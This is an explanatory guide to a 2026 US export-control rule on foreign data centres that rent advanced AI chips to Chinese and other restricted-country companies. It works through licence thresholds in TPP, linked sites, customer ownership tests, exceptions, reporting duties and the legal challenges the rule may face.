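Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy controlled chips could generally rent them in another country, as Alibaba did from Megaspeed. Since 19 November 2026, a company needs a BIS licence to supply controlled chips or servers to a foreign data centre that rents out large amounts of computing power to such companies. The data centre may also need a licence, even for hardware it already has. The rule separately requires a licence for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

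The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). WilmerHale sees this as a sign that US agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. The rule is an "interim final rule", so it took effect at once, although BIS is still accepting comments.

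### When a supplier needs a licence

The new control is section 744.24 of the EAR. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips or servers are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The section covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers of these items and of related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory (3A090.c).

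The test covers the whole data centre, not just the new shipment. Suppose a data centre in Frankfurt already rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company and orders ten more servers for a German bank. Under the wording National Law Review quotes, the supplier needs a licence for the ten servers because they are going to a data centre that "is providing" more than the limit.

Section 744.24 applies to data centres everywhere except in the United States. Chips in a Texas data centre have not left the country, so nobody has exported or reexported them. A Chinese company can therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Texas without anyone needing a licence under this section, while the same rental in Japan would require one. This is an odd result for a rule meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies, though US investigators can reach a data centre in Texas much more easily than one abroad.

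BIS reviews applications case by case. According to The National Law Review, no licence exceptions are available unless BIS provides otherwise. BIS can also inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for particular items because of the risk of a restricted use. The company then needs the licence even if its own checks found nothing.

### How many chips exceed the limit

To check the limit, an operator adds up the TPP of all the chips that restricted-country companies can use. For the H100, the sums are:

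757 × 15,832 = 11,984,824 (below the limit)

758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656 (above the limit)

The table extends National Law Review's estimates for other hardware.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Most units within the limit | Units that exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 758 |
| Server with eight H100s | 126,656 | 94 | 95 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 333 | 334 |
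| Nvidia B300 | about 54,000 | 222 | 223 |
| Rack with 72 B200s | about 2.59 million | 4 | 5 |
| Rack with 72 B300s | about 3.89 million | 3 | 4 |

The TPP figures for the B200 and B300 are rounded, so an operator close to the limit should get exact ones from the manufacturer.

Only the computing power available to restricted-country companies counts towards the limit. An operator with 10,000 H100s that rents 700 of them to Chinese companies is below it. The length of the rental seems to make no difference, because TPP measures speed. A customer that rents 758 H100s for a day has access to as much TPP as one that rents them for a year.

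The limit is low. At about 10 kilowatts each, 95 H100 servers draw roughly 1 megawatt, a tenth of the size at which BIS recommended extra scrutiny in May 2025. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much each year without a licence.

The rule is less clear about how to count several customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s, each has access to about 6.3 million TPP, but together they have 12.7 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule does not clearly settle whether operators must combine these totals. The published text refers to "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another. Until the Bureau of Industry and Security clarifies this, it is safer to combine them.

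### Linked data centres

An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several linked data centres. Data centres are "linked" if a physical or digital network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Suppose a cloud company rents a Chinese customer 500 H100s in Johor and some B200s in Jakarta.

| Chips in Johor | Chips in Jakarta | Aggregate TPP | Licence needed if the sites are linked? |
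|---|---|---|---|
| 500 H100s | 113 B200s | 11,984,000 | No |
| 500 H100s | 114 B200s | 12,020,000 | Yes |

If the sites are not linked, the operator counts each one separately and both are well below the limit.

An ordinary internet connection between two buildings does not seem to be enough to link them, since nearly every data centre has one. But a cloud company that lets customers move a training job from Johor to Jakarta would find it hard to argue that the sites are separate. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating capacity for restricted-country customers from the rest. Such a company should record how it decided which sites are linked, in case BIS asks.

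### Which customers count

Law firms describe the covered customers differently. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes companies located in the restricted countries, or owned or controlled by people or companies there. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) refers to companies located in 22 countries.

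The Bureau of Industry and Security's licence requirement depends only on where the customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Ownership and control come up in a different part of the rule, on the checks that data centres must make. A Chinese shareholder therefore does not automatically make a customer a restricted-country company, but the data centre has to know about the shareholder.

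| Customer | Does its computing power count towards the limit? |
|---|---|
| A games company in Singapore with an ultimate parent in Hangzhou | Yes |
| A Japanese carmaker's subsidiary with its own head office in Shanghai | Probably, because the subsidiary itself has its headquarters in China |
| The Shanghai branch of a Japanese bank | Probably not, because a branch belongs to a company with its headquarters in Japan |
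| A Singapore company in which a Beijing fund owns 20% | Not on that basis alone, but the data centre should record the stake |
| A Singapore company that an investor in Shenzhen controls | Unclear. The operator should find out where the managers really work |

The last case is difficult because the investor is a person, not a parent company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) suggests that BIS may read "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. If so, the Singapore company would count.

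### Customers that work for a Chinese company

A customer from an unrestricted country can also take a data centre over the limit. BIS explains in the introduction to the rule that access "for" a restricted-country company includes access by another customer that:

- trains AI models for that company;
- takes part in training them; or
- provides AI models to that company.

If a software company in Tokyo rents 900 H100s to train a model for a retailer in Shenzhen, the data centre operator is providing about 14.2 million TPP for a company from a restricted country. The operator needs a licence if it knows about the arrangement.

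The third item could reach much further. Suppose the Tokyo company trains a translation model for its own use and later sells a copy to a Chinese airline. Under a literal reading, the company now provides an AI model to a restricted-country company. It is unclear whether all 900 chips would count or only those used for this model. It is also unclear whether letting the airline use the model through a website would be "providing" it.

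An operator should therefore ask customers what they do for others as well as who owns them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give operators a right to this information. The Tokyo company might have to change its terms of service to get answers from its clients.

### What the seller must find out

A supplier that says it did not know about a restricted use must be able to show what it checked. Under a note to section 744.24(a)(1), BIS expects the supplier to obtain information about the data centre's KYC checks and have it ready for BIS. The data centre's checks must cover whether anyone in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from escaping the rule through restructurings or spin-offs.

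To meet this requirement, a supplier could ask the data centre for:

- its written KYC procedure;
- a list of its customers, with the headquarters of each one and its ultimate parent;
- any owners or controllers of those customers in the restricted countries;
- the aggregate TPP that restricted-country companies can use, including at linked sites;
- the names of customers that resell computing power or train models for others.

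If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a restricted use, unless the supplier resolves this red flag before shipping.

Suppose a data centre in Japan replies that its contracts forbid it to name customers. The supplier could ask for an independent auditor's report showing how much computing power goes to restricted-country companies. It could also count the chips, because nobody there can have access to 12 million TPP if the data centre and all its linked sites will have only 600 H100s after the delivery. BIS has not said it would accept either solution, so the supplier should keep a note of its reasoning. The count would also not show whether one Chinese company uses most of the site, which matters under an older rule.

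### The notice to the buyer

A supplier that ships covered hardware without a licence must warn the recipient about later uses. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) places this duty in section 744.24(e). The notice has to explain that:

- using the hardware to give restricted-country companies more than 12 million aggregate TPP requires a BIS licence;
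- the company that uses or transfers the hardware in this way must get the licence itself;
- the recipient must follow the KYC guidance in the EAR.

The supplier should send the notice with the order confirmation and ask the buyer to sign a copy. Prosecutors could later use the signed copy to show that the buyer knew the rule, much as they used Alan Hao Hsu's written acknowledgement in the Hao Global case.

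### When a data centre's customers change

A data centre that received its chips lawfully can later cross the limit without buying anything. BIS treats a change to a restricted use as an in-country transfer, and the owner, operator or other party making the transfer must get a licence.

A rental can start to need a licence because the customer's owner changes, even if the data centre operator does nothing. Suppose a cloud company in Johor rents 900 H100s to a games company in Singapore, and a company in Hangzhou then buys the games company. The contract, the chips and the users stay the same, but about 14.2 million TPP now goes to a restricted-country company. The cloud company would need a licence or would have to cut the rental to 757 H100s.

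A yearly review of customers could miss this for months. The contract should require customers to report a new parent company before the sale closes. The operator should also keep a running total, across all customers, of the TPP available to restricted-country companies, since a small new customer can push it over the limit.

### The exception for recommender systems

A data centre does not need a licence under section 744.24 to provide computing power exclusively for a "commercial recommender system". BIS defines this as a tool that companies design and use only to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. The suggestions may be based on users' behaviour, past purchases or the features of the items. Online shops and social media companies use such systems, and BIS does not see the same threat to national security in them.

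The exception is not automatic. The party relying on it must report the arrangement to BIS online.

Systems that generate new text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify, even if they also make recommendations, as Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains.

| What a Chinese company does with 2,000 rented H100s | Does the exception apply? |
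|---|---|
| Chooses which existing videos to show each user | Yes, if the arrangement is in a report to BIS |
| Chooses products and writes a new description of each for the user | No |
| Ranks videos by day and trains a chatbot at night | No, because the use is not exclusive |
| Ranks videos on 1,500 chips and trains a chatbot on the other 500 | Possibly. The 500 are below the limit if the 1,500 do not count |

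The data centre operator will usually struggle to check what a customer is using the chips for, because a chip running a chatbot looks much the same from outside as one ranking videos. The operator can ask the customer to describe its software and can limit the permitted use in the contract, but the customer could change the software overnight.

### Services that began before 19 November 2026

A data centre that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted-country companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue doing so. An application that BIS is still considering on that date is not enough, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

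BIS has not defined "significant volume" for this purpose. WilmerHale thinks it probably means more than 12 million aggregate TPP. It is also unclear what happens to an operator that misses the deadline, since the only consequence mentioned in the rule is "future export restrictions". BIS could, for example, refuse to license new chips for the operator or put it on the Entity List.

A cloud company that has rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese customer since 2025 can apply for a licence now, reduce the rental to 757 chips by 17 February, or end the service. Before reducing or ending the service, it should check whether the contract lets it do so without paying compensation. If it wants to rely on the exception for recommender systems, it should ask BIS or a lawyer first, because Morrison Foerster finds it unclear how that exception interacts with the deadline.

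The 90 days do not apply to a service that began after the rule took effect. If signing a new Chinese customer in December 2026 would take an operator's total over the limit, the operator needs a licence first.

### The licence requirement for five countries

A supplier also needs a licence to send controlled chips or servers to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The requirement applies however many chips are sent and whatever they are used for, but recipients that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal.

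When BIS reviews an application, it considers national security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how well the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement. A distributor can do little about the last two, but it can strengthen its application with good evidence about the end user and the site.

The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS has also warned that governments tolerating evasion of the rule could face import restrictions, further licence requirements or a worse status under US export controls.

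**Is the United Arab Emirates on the list?**

The Bureau of Industry and Security names only five countries in the rule, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is not one of them. Holland & Knight nevertheless lists the UAE as a sixth destination, with an exception for dealings that involve only preapproved companies. Greenberg Traurig explains that an earlier rule covers the UAE separately and treats it favourably for some exports. A distributor shipping to Abu Dhabi should check that earlier rule and not assume that the exemption below applies there.

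**Recipients with US headquarters**

The five-country requirement does not apply if the ultimate consignee or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. The supplier must instead report each transaction to BIS. This exemption does not affect section 744.24, which also covers American-owned data centres abroad.

| Data centre in Malaysia | Licence under the five-country requirement? | Licence under section 744.24? |
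|---|---|---|
| US parent, no restricted-country customers | No, but the supplier reports the delivery | No |
| US parent, 1,000 H100s rented to a Chinese company | No, but the supplier reports the delivery | Yes |
| Japanese parent, no restricted-country customers | Yes | No |
| Malaysian owners, 1,000 H100s rented to a Chinese company | Yes | Yes |

A US distributor's Singapore subsidiary could receive servers under the exemption. If it then sold them to a local company with no US parent, that sale would normally need a licence.

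**Monthly reports**

Under section 743.10, the report for each month is due by the first business day of the next month. It must include:

- each party to the transaction, its role and its parent company's headquarters;
- the ultimate parents of the consignee and end user;
- the ultimate destination, and any end users other than the consignee;
- the ECCN down to the paragraph, the product name and stock number, the TPP and the quantity;
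- the date of each export, reexport or in-country transfer.

This leaves very little time to report deliveries made at the end of a month. A supplier that delivers servers on Friday 29 January 2027 must report them by Monday 1 February. It should collect the information about parent companies when it takes the order.

### Did the older rule already cover remote users?

BIS claims in the introduction to the rule that some rentals needed a licence even before November 2026. Since 2023, the headquarters test in section 744.23(a)(3) has required a licence to supply controlled chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. BIS says those words have always covered chips for a data centre where such a company is the exclusive or primary remote user. "Primary" means that the company uses more than 50% of the total computing power.

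This test has no minimum size, so a small data centre can fail it while staying far below 12 million TPP.

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to one Chinese company | More than 12 million TPP? | More than 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | No, about 0.9 million | Yes |
| 1,000 | 400 | No, about 6.3 million | No |
| 2,000 | 1,200 | Yes, about 19 million | Yes |
| 10,000 | 800 | Yes, about 12.7 million | No |

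The small data centre in the first row could face a stricter review than the large one in the last row. BIS decides applications under section 744.24 case by case, but under the 2025 text of section 744.23 it applied a presumption of denial to licences for restricted-country companies to receive the strongest chips.

**Arguments about the past**

The wording gives some support to BIS's reading, because a supplier can send something "for" a company without sending it "to" that company. If a Chinese company paid for a data centre's chips and was the only user, it would be natural to say that the supplier had shipped them for that company.

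But BIS did not seem to hold this view in October 2023, when it issued the headquarters test. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) quotes a BIS statement from that month, in which BIS was "concerned" that China could use rented computing power to undermine the 2022 controls and was still evaluating a possible "regulatory response". BIS would have had less reason to keep looking for a response if the new test had already dealt with the main cases. The words "for an entity" also do not include the 50% figure, so a supplier in 2024 could hardly have known where BIS would draw the line.

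Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable", and National Law Review describes them as retroactive. A company facing a penalty could argue that BIS had not given it fair warning.

BIS advises companies that broke the rule, as BIS interprets it, to submit a voluntary self-disclosure. Penalties have a five-year time limit, so the earliest sales, from November 2023, could lead to a case until November 2028. A supplier should first find out whether it sold to any data centre that it knew would mainly serve one Chinese company. If it did, a lawyer can advise whether to disclose the facts while disputing that they were a violation. Not disclosing is riskier if the supplier also had evidence that hardware went to China.

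**Nvidia's 49% limit**

Nvidia reportedly limits its cloud partners' Chinese business to 49%, just below the share at which BIS considers a remote user "primary". It is unclear whether Nvidia chose the figure for that reason.

A cloud company that keeps to Nvidia's 49% limit can still need a licence under section 744.24. If the limit is measured in chips, a data centre with 1,547 H100s could rent 758 of them to Chinese companies, one more than the section allows without a licence. The limit also might not guarantee that a site passes the 50% test, because a company with ten data centres could rent all of one site and very little of the others to Chinese customers and still do less than 49% of its business with them.

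### Can BIS regulate the rental of computing power?

In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

BIS also supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, which would extend ECRA to let the government restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips through cloud services. The bill has not become law. WilmerHale notes that BIS apparently thought it needed this change, and questions whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the November rule without it.

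BIS can reply that it is still regulating hardware. It has long required licences for goods because of how the buyer will use them, for example to help build missiles. Requiring a licence for new H100s that will serve a large Chinese customer follows the same pattern, and this part of the rule seems fairly secure.

BIS has a weaker case for requiring a licence for servers that arrived lawfully in 2024 and have not moved since, because it has to treat gaining a new remote customer as a transfer of the machine. The EAR define a change of end use or end user abroad as a transfer, but under the 2009 advice the customer received only a service.

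The 90-day deadline is even harder to defend, because BIS has not identified which EAR prohibition a licence for an existing service would lift.

A court might have to settle these questions. The limits on court review that hamper challenges to the Entity List matter less here, because a company can still argue that BIS has exceeded its powers. Ignoring the rule to test that argument would be too risky for most operators, because those that depend on US-designed chips could lose their supply long before a judge ruled.

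### What cloud companies and colocation operators can check

A cloud company can ask each customer about its parent company, record the answer, and limit how many chips the account can use. The company's main difficulty is with customers that resell the computing power.

A colocation operator has a harder task, because it normally cannot see who rents its tenants' servers. WilmerHale reads the rule as covering anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it. An operator could argue that it does not "possess" a tenant's server in its building, but it should not rely on that argument, since the EAR also prohibit it from storing or servicing hardware when it knows of a violation.

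**Working out the maximum**

The operator can start by counting the tenant's servers at its site. A tenant with 90 H100 servers has 720 chips and an aggregate TPP of about 11.4 million, so it cannot exceed the limit at that site, whoever its customers are. The operator then only needs to ask whether the tenant has linked servers elsewhere and whether one restricted-country company uses more than half of the computing power.

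Electricity use is a less reliable guide, because newer chips do more calculations for the same power. The operator should ask for the model and number of the chips and compare the answer with what it sees in the racks.

**Questions for larger tenants**

If a tenant has enough chips to exceed the limit, the operator depends on the tenant's answers. The lease could require the tenant to:

- state how much aggregate TPP restricted-country companies can use, and update the figure every month;
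- check the owners of its own customers, and make resellers do the same;
- report any new customer or takeover that would bring the total above an agreed level, such as 10 million;
- let an independent auditor inspect its customer records;
- stop the restricted use, or accept the end of the lease, if it has no licence.

An auditor can solve part of the confidentiality problem, because the operator needs the total, not the names. But the tenant may know only the reseller that rents its chips, and the reseller may know only another reseller. Each added company makes the final answer less reliable. An operator can at least argue that it did not know of a restricted use if it asked these questions and received consistent answers, but not if it deliberately avoided asking.

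Lenders have reason to ask the same questions. Katten lists companies that finance foreign data centres among those the rule may affect. If a data centre earns most of its income from Chinese customers and fails to get a licence, it may be unable to repay its loans.

### Reactions and possible changes

Suppliers have reacted by limiting sales, as Nvidia reportedly did in Southeast Asia, or by asking for more information. Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, can help show that chips have not moved, but whether section 744.24 applies also depends on who is using them.

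The "trusted access" arrangements that Singapore and the United States have agreed to work on could make licences easier to get, because BIS considers a country's cooperation when it reviews an application.

American cloud companies may face further rules. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that President Trump has spoken about possible restrictions on data centres that US companies run abroad, though it is unclear what policy might follow. Suppliers that rely on the exemption for US-headquartered recipients should therefore avoid promising deliveries far in advance.

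Companies can send BIS comments until 19 January 2027. Greenberg Traurig gives the deadline as 18 January, the 60th day, but that is a federal holiday. Morrison Foerster suggests commenting on the 12 million threshold and on how to add up computing power across sites. BIS may change either, but the rule applies in the meantime. The licence deadline for operators with existing Chinese customers is only 29 days after the comment period ends.
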